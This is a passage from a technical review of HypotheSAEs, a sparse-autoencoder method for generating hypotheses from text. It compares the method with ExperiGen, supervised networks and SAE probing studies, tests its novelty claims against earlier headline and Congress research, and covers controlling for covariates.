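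| | ExperiGen | HypotheSAEs | HypoGeniC | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: significant hypotheses | 21 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Speeches: significant hypotheses | 20 | 12 | 5 | – |
| Ten tasks: significant hypotheses | 157 | 76 | 37 | – |
| Headlines: accuracy | 70% | 62% | 63% | 68% |
| Speeches: accuracy | 79% | 74% | 73% | 74% |

ExperiGen produced about twice as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs. This is evidence against Peng and colleagues' view that other methods are less equipped to list unknown concepts, although the results for the three older competing methods are consistent with that view.

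The comparison has weaknesses, however. ExperiGen has 21 hypotheses on headlines, so it could propose more than the 20 that each method had in the original comparison, and more attempts tend to give more successes. The paper's counts for speeches are also inconsistent, with 22 for ExperiGen and 15 for HypotheSAEs given elsewhere. Many of the ten tasks have too little data to suit an SAE, but ExperiGen also leads on the much larger set of speeches.

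The accuracy figures are less useful for judging discovery. GPT-4o predicted the winning headline better without hypotheses than with those from HypotheSAEs, but predictions made without hypotheses don't explain why a headline won.

ExperiGen's results come partly from feedback, not just from the number of hypotheses it proposes. In a separate test on headlines, it found 18 significant hypotheses with feedback, but only 10 when it generated the same number of candidates all at once and kept the best. Feedback also helps it drop misleading hypotheses. Both ExperiGen and HypotheSAEs found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts a Republican speaker, but ExperiGen then checked whether the majority party uses the phrase more, and rejected the hypothesis. When data scientists reviewed the accepted hypotheses, they rejected under 5% of ExperiGen's and 20 to 25% of those from the older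 methods.

ExperiGen can also use information that isn't in the text's embedding. On a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds, it found that the first reply to a post succeeds 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later replies. HypotheSAEs couldn't have found this, because the input to its SAE doesn't include a reply's position in the thread.

Better language models probably help agents more than they help HypotheSAEs. When Sengupta and colleagues changed the model that proposes ExperiGen's hypotheses from Qwen3-32B to OpenAI's o3, accuracy on headlines from a different source or period rose from 66% to 70%. In HypotheSAEs, a better model can improve the labels and annotations, but it can only describe patterns that the SAE and the lasso have already selected. Even o3, from 2025, is far behind the models of late 2026, so the published comparisons probably understate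 what agents can now do.

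## Comparison with models trained on the outcome

HypotheSAEs has an advantage over prompting because it learns from every training text, whereas a prompt holds only a few. But an ordinary regression from the embeddings to the outcome also uses every text, without needing an SAE. The SAE is therefore worth training only if it provides something that a model trained directly on the outcome can't.

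Using sparse autoencoders doesn't improve predictions. Movva and colleagues measured how well they could predict the outcome at each step from the embeddings to the finished labels, and they lost some accuracy along the way on all three datasets.

### Where predictive power is lost

For each dataset, they fitted four regressions on the training texts, using different predictors:

- the 1,536 numbers of the embedding
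- the activations of all the latents (288 for headlines, 1,024 for reviews and 4,096 for speeches)
- the activations of the 20 selected latents
- the annotations for the 20 labels

The table shows what happened to the predictions from each set of predictors to the next.

| | Embedding to all latents | All latents to 20 latents | 20 latents to their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | −0.08 AUC | At most a smaller loss | At most a smaller loss |
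| Reviews | Little loss | Little loss | −0.06 $R^2$ |
| Speeches | No loss | The only loss | No loss |

The headline labels reach a joint AUC of 0.69, so the embeddings must reach roughly 0.77 or more. Replacing the embeddings with latents therefore loses up to about 30% of their advantage over guessing, before any selection or labelling.

Such a loss isn't inevitable. An SAE computes its activations from the embedding alone, so it can't add information, but it can make the information easier for a linear regression to use. In the toy example with five restaurant reviews, a regression on three latents (rude staff, illness and plans to return) fits every star rating exactly, while a regression on the three embedding numbers can't, because the direction for pizza overlaps with those for rudeness and illness. On the real headlines, any such gain was smaller than the loss.

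Movva and colleagues suggest using this kind of profile to decide what to improve. A large loss between the embeddings and the full set of latents suggests that the SAE or the dataset is too small. For headlines, a larger SAE didn't help, which suggests that the dataset is too small. Adding headlines without click data might help, since SAE training doesn't use the outcome. However, headlines from another site could also lead the SAE to learn distinctions that don't matter at Upworthy.

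If performance drops when the latents are cut down to 20, then 20 are too few. This is the most encouraging kind of loss, because the remaining latents may contain further hypotheses. They did for the speeches, where Movva and colleagues found 15 significant hypotheses when they generated 20, and 33 when they generated 100.

A loss at the last step could come from labels that describe the latents badly, an annotating model that applies the labels badly, or yes-or-no answers that are too coarse. For example, a mildly annoyed review and a furious one can both fit a label about rude staff, but the latent may activate more strongly on one than the other. To check for coarseness, a researcher could convert the activations to zeros and ones and refit the regression. If it still predicted the outcome better than the regression on the annotations, the remaining gap would come from the labels or the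 annotator.

Movva and colleagues conclude that there may be little left to find if the labels predict almost as well as the embeddings. Little predictive power may be left, but there could still be hypotheses that the labels miss. The label about food poisoning explains only 2% of the variation in star ratings, so an SAE without a latent for it would predict the ratings almost as well. The profile also uses the embeddings' performance as the upper limit, so it can't reveal a predictor that the embeddings don't contain, such as a comment's position in a Reddit thread.

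### Versions without an SAE

To find out what the SAE contributes, Movva and colleagues replaced it with three alternatives and kept the rest of the procedure:

- **Raw embeddings.** The lasso selects 20 of the 1,536 embedding numbers, and GPT-4o labels each as if it were a latent.
- **Principal components.** The embedding is first reduced to 256 new numbers, each a weighted mix of the original ones, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between texts as possible. The lasso selects 20 of these.
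- **Supervised network.** A small neural network learns to predict the outcome from the embedding through a single layer of 20 units, and GPT-4o labels the units.

| | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Average joint prediction | Average fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.717 | 0.836 |
| Raw embeddings | 30 | 0.706 | 0.545 |
| Supervised network | 27 | 0.699 | 0.640 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.547 |

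The prediction column averages the AUCs for headlines and speeches with the $R^2$ for reviews. The SAE leads by only 0.011 on this average, so its 15 additional significant hypotheses hardly improve the predictions. Its main advantage is its labels, which are more faithful and overlap less. Movva and colleagues also found them more specific.

The alternatives' average fidelity scores are all below the 0.67 that a label with no content would get, but half of the hypotheses from raw embeddings were still significant. This can happen because, if an embedding number is correlated with star ratings, texts with high and low values will tend to differ in how satisfied the customer was. GPT-4o can write a label based on that difference, and the label can predict ratings even if it describes the number poorly. Some of HypotheSAEs' success probably arises in the same way and would remain with a worse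 set of latents.

The comparison may also favour the SAE. Movva and colleagues developed the labelling procedure on SAE latents, which are zero in most texts. An embedding number is almost never zero, so a low value doesn't mean a concept is absent. Movva and colleagues also give the counts only as totals over the three datasets. The SAE's lead would mean less if it came mostly from reviews, where its hypotheses are the most repetitive.

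### Why supervised units are generic and repetitive

The supervised network has the closest thing to a fair chance, since its units exist only to predict the outcome. But this is also why they are hard to label. In the simplest network of this kind, unit $j$ computes $h_j = w_j \cdot e$ from the embedding $e$, and the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j v_j h_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j w_j\Big) \cdot e.$$

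Only the combined direction in brackets affects the prediction, so every way of dividing it among the 20 units is equally accurate. Training with squared error on one text changes the weights of unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(y - \hat{y})\,v_j\,e,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The vector $(y - \hat{y})\,e$ is the same for all 20 units, and only the multiplier $v_j$ differs. If the weights start out small, the units therefore tend to line up along one direction. Networks with nonlinear units allow more variety, but training still encourages it only where it improves the predictions.

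For restaurant reviews, the shared direction is roughly how unhappy the customer is. Ten reviews at the unhappy end might complain about rude staff, food poisoning, cold food and wrong bills. A language model asked to name one feature they all share can say little more specific than "expresses dissatisfaction". If several units share this direction, the model will give them nearly the same label, and few of those labels will be significant in the joint regression.

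An SAE has to use separate latents for these complaints even if they come with the same star rating, because one shared latent would reconstruct their embeddings poorly.

NLParam also labels the units of a network trained on the outcome and produced 24 significant hypotheses. Labelling the supervised network's units with HypotheSAEs' own procedure produced 27. This suggests that NLParam's low count is due more to its units than to how it labels them.

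The supervised approach has an advantage when a rare concept strongly predicts the outcome. Training on the outcome rewards the network for detecting that concept, while an SAE may never learn a latent for it. A method that combined the two objectives might do better than either, but Movva and colleagues didn't test one.

### Negative results from other uses of SAEs

Researchers who use SAEs to study language models have also compared them with simpler methods, and the SAEs have often performed worse. Many of these comparisons involve probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations.

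In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained five standard kinds of probe on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B, and compared them with probes that used 16 or 128 latents from existing SAEs. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation texts and tested it on new ones. When the options included SAE probes, they chose SAE probes for 14 tasks, but the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the standard probes alone.

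Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less than one that uses thousands of unlabelled numbers. But SAE probes gave no improvement on average when there were few training texts, classes of very unequal size or wrong labels in the training data. They also often did worse than the other probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French texts.

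One example from Kantamneni and colleagues is close to what HypotheSAEs is for. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. This led them to a flaw in the dataset that nobody had asked about, which was that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But when they then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw.

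*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. For example, SAE probes that used all the tokens in a text beat standard probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the standard probes also had a good way of using all the tokens.

They do concede that SAEs have one theoretical advantage. An ordinary probe can reveal only the single most relevant broad feature, while an SAE probe splits into latents that may reveal several independent ones. The supervised units and the latents in HypotheSAEs differ in the same way. The punctuation example doesn't test this advantage because one feature was enough.

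*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs can detect a concept described in words. The 500 concepts came from the labels of existing latents, and language models wrote texts with and without each concept. The table shows the average AUC for some of the methods.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
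| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Latent chosen for its performance on example texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent that had the concept as its label | 0.695 |

The large gap between the two SAE results suggests that bad labels explain much of the worse one. A latent's label was a poor guide to what activated it, but a different latent often detected the labeled concept well. HypotheSAEs is closer to the method behind the better result, because it chooses latents by their activations and the outcome, and only then labels them. But the better result is about as good as counting words, and Wu and colleagues note that word counts benefit from quirks of machine-written text.

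Wu and colleagues also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations as it generates text so that a concept appears in the output. On a scale from 0 to 2, SAEs scored 0.165 and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. They labelled latents by matching their activations to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with latents chosen and labelled this way worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Their result suggests that the earlier labels were partly responsible for the low SAE score.

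In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would deprioritize SAE research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that weren't in the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the ordinary probes, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Similar information loss may explain the 0.08 drop in AUC on headlines.

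These results apply only partly to HypotheSAEs. The SAEs in these studies were trained on large general collections and worked on single tokens, while HypotheSAEs trains its own on whole texts from the dataset being studied. This difference can matter, since the gap between the SAEs and the linear probes shrank by about half when Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chatbot conversations. On reviews and speeches, the latents in HypotheSAEs predicted the outcome about as well as the embeddings did.

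### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results and the success of HypotheSAEs are compatible. When a researcher wants to detect or steer a concept they have already named, it is easy to collect examples and train a probe, and an SAE only loses information. In hypothesis generation, the researcher doesn't yet know which concept predicts the outcome and has to find it. Peng and colleagues call such a concept "unknown" even if it is familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

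They also argue that an unreliable latent does less harm in hypothesis generation. A classifier that depends on a latent makes a mistake whenever the latent does. The final test in HypotheSAEs uses the latent's label instead of the latent itself. If the latent missed half of the headlines about surprise, the label could still be used to find them, and if the label predicted nothing, the test would show it.

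This is a good reason not to judge HypotheSAEs by its probing accuracy, and some critics accept part of the argument. Wu and colleagues note that the supervised methods in *AxBench* need the concepts in advance and the two approaches can complement each other. Smith and colleagues list hypothesis generation on text datasets among the few promising uses of SAEs.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts is not always clear. Peng and colleagues classify all 113 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks as detecting known concepts. But in a task such as recognising front-page headlines, researchers know which headlines made the front page without knowing which features put them there. A researcher could run HypotheSAEs on the same data. The two uses differ in whether the researcher wants a prediction or a description in words, and Kantamneni and colleagues mainly scored the predictions.

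Another limit of the final test is that it can reject a bad hypothesis but can't show that a good one is missing, because a concept without a latent never gets a label to test. Since the method's purpose is discovery, missing concepts are a more serious problem than a few unreliable latents, and they may be common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features and trained four leading types of SAE on it. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Small SAEs trained on text embeddings may do better or worse, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the SAE has found the right concepts.

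The evidence that SAEs are especially good at discovery is also thin. Peng and colleagues describe two positive studies in detail. One is the HypotheSAEs paper, which has the same five authors as the position paper. In the other, Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of SAEs to trace how a language model produces its answers. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of verse that ended in that word, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Further experiments supported this, but the study provides little evidence about predicting outcomes from text.

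Peng and colleagues also cite other teams' work on proteins, genomes and differences between language models. Other researchers have applied the approach to text. Examples include Xu and colleagues' rules for covariates and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which combines SAE-based hypotheses with large-scale statistical testing. This work shows interest from outside the original group, but adoption alone doesn't show how the method compares with a strong alternative.

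In an online discussion of the DeepMind announcement, the interpretability researcher Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not have produced better probes, so the experiments provided little evidence about whether SAEs find real concepts. One participant replied that SAEs were best seen as an unsupervised technique, like clustering. The participant said they could be useful for generating hypotheses, but that it was unclear whether they did this better than other techniques, especially those that don't need access to a model's internals. ExperiGen's language-model agents, which don't need that access, have since found more significant hypotheses than HypotheSAEs.

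Among unsupervised methods, the best independent comparison uses images. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether different methods could rediscover object categories that people had labelled in photographs, without training on those labels. The SAEs found more consistent concepts than k-means clustering or principal components. K-means failed to find people, and its closest cluster responded to roads. But semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method that rebuilds each input as a sum of learned directions with no negative weights, also performed strongly and found both people and toilets. Movva and colleagues didn't compare their SAE with this method on text, so a simpler method might provide some of the SAE's advantage over raw embeddings and principal components.

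## Comparison with what earlier studies had found

The comparisons so far were between HypotheSAEs and other methods run on the same texts. Movva and colleagues also claim to have used it to make new discoveries about Upworthy headlines and speeches in Congress, which researchers had already studied in detail. Whether that claim holds depends on what counts as missing a predictor in the earlier work.

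### Three meanings of "missed"

| Meaning | How to test it | What Movva and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| A rival method, run on the same texts, did not return the predictor | Compare the methods' lists | Counted significant hypotheses (45 of 60, against at most 24 for a rival) |
| The predictor improves on predictions made from published findings | Put both in one regression | Did this for speeches and headlines |
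| Experts did not know about the predictor | Ask them before they see the results | Did not test it |

A hypothesis can pass one of these tests and fail another. HypoGeniC and NLParam also found that questions get fewer clicks, but that hypothesis could still improve on a published list that leaves it out. In the speeches, "criticizes Republican leadership or policies" might add a lot to a list of phrases, but no political scientist would be surprised that it predicts a Democratic speaker.

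An effect may also be missing from a published study because the researchers never tested for it. Peng and colleagues contrast HypotheSAEs with hypothesis-driven studies, in which researchers decide in advance which features of a headline to test. Such a study might leave out videos because the researchers didn't choose to test them.

Movva and colleagues did not compare their hypotheses about restaurant reviews with any published findings, so the claim of novelty applies only to those about headlines and speeches.

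### Partisan phrases in Congress

For the speeches, the published findings are a list of phrases compiled by the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy. Their paper *Measuring Polarization in High-Dimensional Data* (2016) studies how partisan the language of Congress was from 1873 to 2016. The journal version, *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2019), defines partisanship as how easily an observer could infer a speaker's party from a single utterance. By this measure, partisanship stayed low and fairly steady for about a century, then rose sharply in the early 1990s.

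An earlier study identified 150 phrases of two or three words that mark Republican speakers and 150 that mark Democrats. Movva and colleagues predicted each speaker's party from counts of these phrases in each speech, with an AUC of 0.61. In one run, HypotheSAEs generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant. Adding those 33 to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of them stayed significant when the regression included the phrases.

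The gain is too large to be due to chance. Adding useless predictors always improves the fit a little, but by a rough calculation, 33 of them would raise the AUC on 12,000 speeches by less than 0.01.

A phrase such as "oil companies" does not show whether Democrats support or criticise the companies. The corresponding label from HypotheSAEs, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", makes their position clear. Other labels describe arguments that a speaker can make without using any particular phrase, such as criticising how the government allocates resources by contrasting needs at home with actions abroad.

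The same example shows how a hypothesis can stay significant without being new. Suppose 80 speeches criticise the oil industry, 60 by Democrats and 20 by Republicans, and 40% of each group contain the words "oil companies". The phrase appears in 32 of the 80 speeches. The other 48 might mention Exxon's profits or the price of petrol instead, and 36 of them are by Democrats, so the label still predicts party among speeches that lack the phrase. With enough such speeches, its coefficient will be significant even after controlling for the phrase. But anyone who had seen "oil companies" on the Democratic list would already have suspected that Democrats criticise the industry more.

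The phrase list is also a weak baseline. Gentzkow and colleagues wanted to measure partisanship over time, and their model covers far more phrases than the 300 on the list. Many of the ten-sentence chunks in the test probably contain none of the 300, so the list gives the regression no information about them. It's also unclear whether the regression weighted each phrase separately or used one total per party. Using totals would make the baseline even weaker. A harder test would fit the lasso to all the two- and three-word phrases in the training speeches, but Movva and colleagues don't report one.

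Other methods would probably pass this test too. BERTopic, NLParam and HypoGeniC all scored above 0.61 on the speeches with only 20 hypotheses each and without using the phrases, so improving on the phrase list doesn't require an SAE.

### Five published hypotheses about headlines

The test on headlines is fairer in one respect, because the published findings are also sentences. In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross set out to find new insights for marketing researchers. They combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments to generate hypotheses from more than 60,000 headlines, then tested some of the hypotheses on 1,600 other headline experiments and more than 5,000 social media posts.

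Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini annotate the held-out headlines for five of these hypotheses, each of which Batista and Ross had validated with human annotators. The five hypotheses reached an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant.

Fifteen hypotheses have an obvious advantage over five. The advantage isn't mainly due to chance, since 15 useless predictors would add less than 0.01 here too. But any long list of reasonable hypotheses would probably have improved on the five. The 20 hypotheses from each of the three rival methods scored above 0.59 by themselves, even BERTopic's. It would be more informative to compare the five with the best five from HypotheSAEs, chosen on the training data.

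The change of annotator may also have lowered the result for the published hypotheses. If GPT-4o-mini applied them less accurately than people had, 0.59 is too low an estimate of how well they predict.

Some of the 15 hypotheses also closely resemble findings by Batista and Ross. They report that focusing on positive human behaviour lowers engagement, and HypotheSAEs found that headlines about initiatives that help a community get fewer clicks. They also report that references to multimedia, such as GIFs and videos, affect engagement, and HypotheSAEs found that headlines mentioning videos get more clicks. If these two findings are among the five, the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs stayed significant alongside others that express much the same idea.

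Batista and Ross found that the effect of multimedia was positive in one domain and negative in another. HypotheSAEs could not have found this difference because it used headlines from only one site.

### Studies that counted words

Several teams had already studied the Upworthy headlines by counting words from ready-made lists. Movva and colleagues didn't add these counts to their regression, so they compare their findings with the earlier ones only by meaning.

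The best-known result is about negative words. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 53,699 headlines from 12,448 experiments. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and also found that negative words attract more clicks, but found no significant effect of positive words.

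The hypotheses from HypotheSAEs agree with this and are more specific. Headlines get more clicks if they describe embarrassing or uncomfortable situations, or a response to offensive behaviour. The detail is useful because negative emotions don't all have the same effect. Robertson and colleagues found that words for sadness raised clicks, words for fear lowered them, and words for anger had no clear effect. The finding about offensive behaviour is only partly new, because their exploratory analyses had already found that headlines expressing outrage or disapproval got more clicks.

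In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky had people check that the word counts measured the intended qualities. According to Movva and colleagues, one of that paper's findings is that words from a dictionary of emotional intensity raise clicks. An editor would find the newer hypothesis, "being surprised, shocked, or unprepared", much easier to apply, but it is narrower because surprise is only one intense emotion.

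Gligorić and colleagues also studied pronouns. Their figures imply that a headline with "he", "she" or "it" beats one without about 55% of the time, if the two are equal on everything else the researchers measured. A headline with "we" or "our" wins only about 46% of the time. HypotheSAEs found that headlines about a woman's personal journey or a male protagonist get more clicks, and those about collective responsibility get fewer. Readers may be responding to these subjects or to the pronouns that tend to come with them. Robertson and colleagues found that moral words lower clicks, which would also fit the hypothesis about collective responsibility.

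| Earlier finding | Closest hypothesis from HypotheSAEs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Negative words get more clicks | Embarrassing situations; responses to offensive behaviour | Sharper |
| Positive words get fewer | Initiatives that help a community | Sharper |
| Emotionally intense words get more | Being surprised, shocked or unprepared | Sharper but narrower |
| "He", "she" and "it" get more | A woman's personal journey; a male protagonist | Sharper |
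| "We" and "our" get fewer | Collective responsibility or action | Similar |
| Stories on government and the economy get fewer | Politicians or political topics | Similar |
| References to multimedia change engagement | Videos | Much the same |

About 11 of the 15 significant hypotheses have a counterpart in earlier studies, if we also count photographs as a match for multimedia and surprising events as a match for emotional intensity. The other four are about questions to the reader, environmental issues, looking or seeing, and claims that something is unique or the best. These four are the most likely to be new, though a wider literature search might find earlier versions of them too.

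Movva and colleagues argue that the sharper hypotheses give researchers richer insights. That may well be true, but comparing meanings can't show whether "embarrassing situations" predicts clicks better than a count of negative words. Testing this would only require adding the word counts to the regression.

The HypotheSAEs study used more reliable data than the two word-count studies from 2023. Movva and colleagues removed about 28,000 rows from the period with suspect randomisation, while the word-count studies came out before the archive's creators warned about the problem.

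### Earlier findings that HypotheSAEs did not recover

To learn how much HypotheSAEs misses, researchers would need to take a set of published findings and count how many it recovers. Movva and colleagues don't report such a test, though they had some of the results needed for one. Their regression, in which all 15 of their hypotheses about headlines were significant, also produced a coefficient for each of the five hypotheses from Batista and Ross. Any of the five that stayed significant would be a predictor that the 15 didn't fully capture.

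The five hypotheses from Batista and Ross seem to add very little to the headline hypotheses from HypotheSAEs. In the published results, all 20 of the HypotheSAEs hypotheses reach an AUC of 0.69 by themselves, and the 15 significant ones together with the five reach 0.70. This suggests that HypotheSAEs had already captured most of what the five predict. The same comparison can't be made for the speeches, because Movva and colleagues give no AUC for the 33 hypotheses without the phrases.

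HypotheSAEs did less well at recovering findings about grammar and length. Gligorić and colleagues registered 11 predictions about wording before they saw most of the data, and the results supported seven. Three of these have a rough counterpart among the 15 significant hypotheses (negative words, "he" or "she", and "we"). The other four have none:

- "I", "me" and "my" get more clicks
- "they" and "their" get more clicks
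- "a" and "an" get more clicks
- longer headlines get more clicks

Sample size may account for most of these gaps. Gligorić and colleagues had about 5.5 times as many pairs as the 4,400 in HypotheSAEs' final test. If the effects were equally large in both sets, those of "they", "a" and length would probably not have been significant even if HypotheSAEs had proposed them. The effect of "I" probably would have been. It had the largest coefficient in the study, so it is the clearest example of a known predictor that HypotheSAEs missed. The embeddings may represent such small words poorly, or the lasso may have selected other latents instead.

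HypotheSAEs also cannot express some kinds of finding. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) used 8,977 experiments to study how concrete a headline should be. Publishers often keep headlines vague to make readers curious, but earlier experiments had given conflicting results about whether this works. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias found that it depends on the other headlines. A more concrete headline got more clicks when the others were too vague and fewer when they were too concrete.

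Suppose a concrete headline is 10 percentage points more likely to win in half of the experiments and 10 points less likely in the other half, so the average effect of concreteness is zero. The lasso gives each latent a single coefficient, so it would probably discard a latent for concreteness, even though concreteness matters in every experiment. Robertson and colleagues also found that negative words help most in headlines about government and the economy. For the same reason, HypotheSAEs could find that negativity helps on average, but not that its effect depends on the topic.

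### Whether experts already knew

The three outside researchers rated the hypotheses only on helpfulness and clarity. A researcher might find a hypothesis helpful because it confirms something they already suspected, so the ratings don't measure novelty.

Novelty is hard to judge once the results are known, because earlier theories often support opposite predictions. Gligorić and colleagues cite some research suggesting that positive language appeals to readers and some suggesting that negative language does. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words for fear would raise clicks, and found the opposite. An expert could therefore find a theory to fit almost any result, even one they could not have predicted.

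Some of the headline hypotheses fit theories that researchers had already connected to Upworthy. In a 2021 draft of *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky list sensory cues and gaps in the reader's knowledge among the factors that might motivate people to click. The hypotheses about pictures, videos and seeing things are close to sensory cues, and those about surprise are close to knowledge gaps.

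A better test would be to ask experts, before they see any results, to predict whether each feature raises or lowers clicks. Any hypotheses on which they did no better than chance would be meaningfully new to them. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, ordinary people couldn't tell which headlines would win, so some of the headline hypotheses might well surprise experts too.

A comparison with earlier studies would probably show fewer new findings among the speeches. Movva and colleagues' 20-hypothesis run produced 15 significant hypotheses, including that Democrats criticise tax breaks for the wealthy and the handling of the Iraq war, and that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration. Three of the seven that point to Republicans are about procedure, such as scheduling votes. A political scientist could have guessed most of the others, even though a list of phrases doesn't capture them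 well.

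## Controlling for topic, setting and period

Some hypotheses predict the outcome well but are misleading. In the speeches from 2005–07, the hypothesis most strongly associated with Republican speakers is "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'", with a separation score of 0.30. Members of Congress use the phrase to speed up routine business, which was mostly the job of the Republican majority, so it reflects that role rather than what either party believed.

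Movva and colleagues found two more hypotheses of this kind, about Senate committee hearings (0.18) and the scheduling of votes (0.17). BERTopic also returned three procedural hypotheses on the same speeches, with scores from 0.20 to 0.39, so the SAE isn't the cause of the problem. Procedural content does distinguish the two parties' speeches in those years. Testing on held-out speeches can't reveal the problem, because they come from the same Congress.

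Sengupta and colleagues exposed it with ExperiGen, which used speeches from other years. When ExperiGen controlled for the session of Congress, the link between the phrase and Republicans disappeared, and in the 103rd Congress, where Democrats had the majority, it reversed. A hypothesis about mentions of civil rights survived the same kind of check. (The paper describes its speeches as coming from 2005–07 in one place and from the 104th to 109th Congresses in another, so it is unclear exactly which data each step used.)

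Separating the effect of party from the effect of running the floor requires speeches from periods with different majorities. In 2005–07, every Republican was in the majority and every Democrat was in the minority, so a regression on those years alone could not distinguish the two effects.

### Deleting the procedural speeches

Several studies of congressional language avoid the problem by deleting procedural speeches before the analysis. *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches reveals a shift from evidence to intuition* (Aroyehun et al., 2024) uses a vote among several classifiers to decide whether each speech is procedural. *Politics of Feelings* (2026) uses a Llama 3 model to identify and remove purely procedural speeches, leaving about 1.77 million from 1973 to 2024. *Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026) also removes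 speeches by presiding officers, which mainly concern the agenda and whose turn it is to speak.

Deletion works when the misleading pattern comes from a type of text that nobody wants to study, but the pattern often comes from text that researchers need. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that talk of national parks predicts a speaker's party. This happens because public land is unevenly spread across the states, not because parks are a partisan issue. Speeches about parks are still policy speeches, so deleting them would throw away useful data.

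### Rare subgroups and reversals

Xu and colleagues instead change how the method selects latents. The researcher names one or more covariates, which are known attributes of the texts such as topic or period, and the method searches for differences between texts with the same covariate values. The researcher has to know which comparisons make sense but doesn't need a hypothesis in advance. Plain lasso selection ignores covariates and can go wrong in two ways.

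One problem is that the relevant subgroup may be rare. Suppose a feature present in half of all speeches has a separation score of 0.1. Using it to predict party reduces the average squared error by 0.0025. Another feature has a score of 0.4, but only within speeches on health, which are 5% of the total. Even if half of those speeches contain it, using it reduces the average squared error across all speeches by at most 0.002. The lasso would tend to select the weaker feature because it applies to more speeches.

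An effect may also reverse between subgroups, as the effect of concrete headlines does. The table shows an invented example, with 100 speeches from each party under each majority.

| | Republicans using the phrase | Democrats using the phrase | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | +0.31 |
| Democratic majority | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −0.31 |
| Both together | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0 |

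The phrase is informative under either majority, but the lasso would discard it because the two effects cancel. Subgroups of unequal size cause a different error. If 95% of the speeches came from periods with a Republican majority, the overall score would be 0.28, and the phrase would look like a sign of a Republican speaker under either majority.

### Adding interactions

For effects that reverse, Xu and colleagues let each latent have a different coefficient in each subgroup. They call this interaction-lasso. If $c_{ip}$ is the value of covariate $p$ for text $i$, the score used to predict the outcome is

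$$\eta_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} + \sum_p \delta_p c_{ip} + \sum_p \sum_j \gamma_{pj}\, z_{ij}\, c_{ip}.$$

The last term multiplies every latent by every covariate. The lasso penalises all these coefficients, and the method ranks each latent by its largest coefficient in absolute value, either $\beta_j$ or one of the $\gamma_{pj}$. The $\delta_p$ only adjust for the covariates, and the method never turns them into hypotheses.

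In the example, suppose the covariate is 1 under a Republican majority and 0 under a Democratic one. An ordinary regression without a penalty would give the phrase a $\beta$ of −0.3125 and a $\gamma$ of 0.625. Its effect is then −0.3125 under Democrats and −0.3125 + 0.625 = +0.3125 under Republicans. The large $\gamma$ puts the phrase near the top of the ranking, even though its overall effect is zero.

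This flexibility requires a lot of data. With 4,096 latents, three covariates add 12,288 columns to the regression, most of which are almost all zeros. If a latent is active in 3% of texts and a covariate applies to 5%, their product is nonzero in only about 15 of 10,000 texts, assuming the two are unrelated. Estimates from so few texts are noisy, so interaction-lasso tends to fail when the subgroup of interest is rare.

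### Removing subgroup averages

For rare subgroups, Xu and colleagues subtract the subgroup's average from every activation and every outcome:

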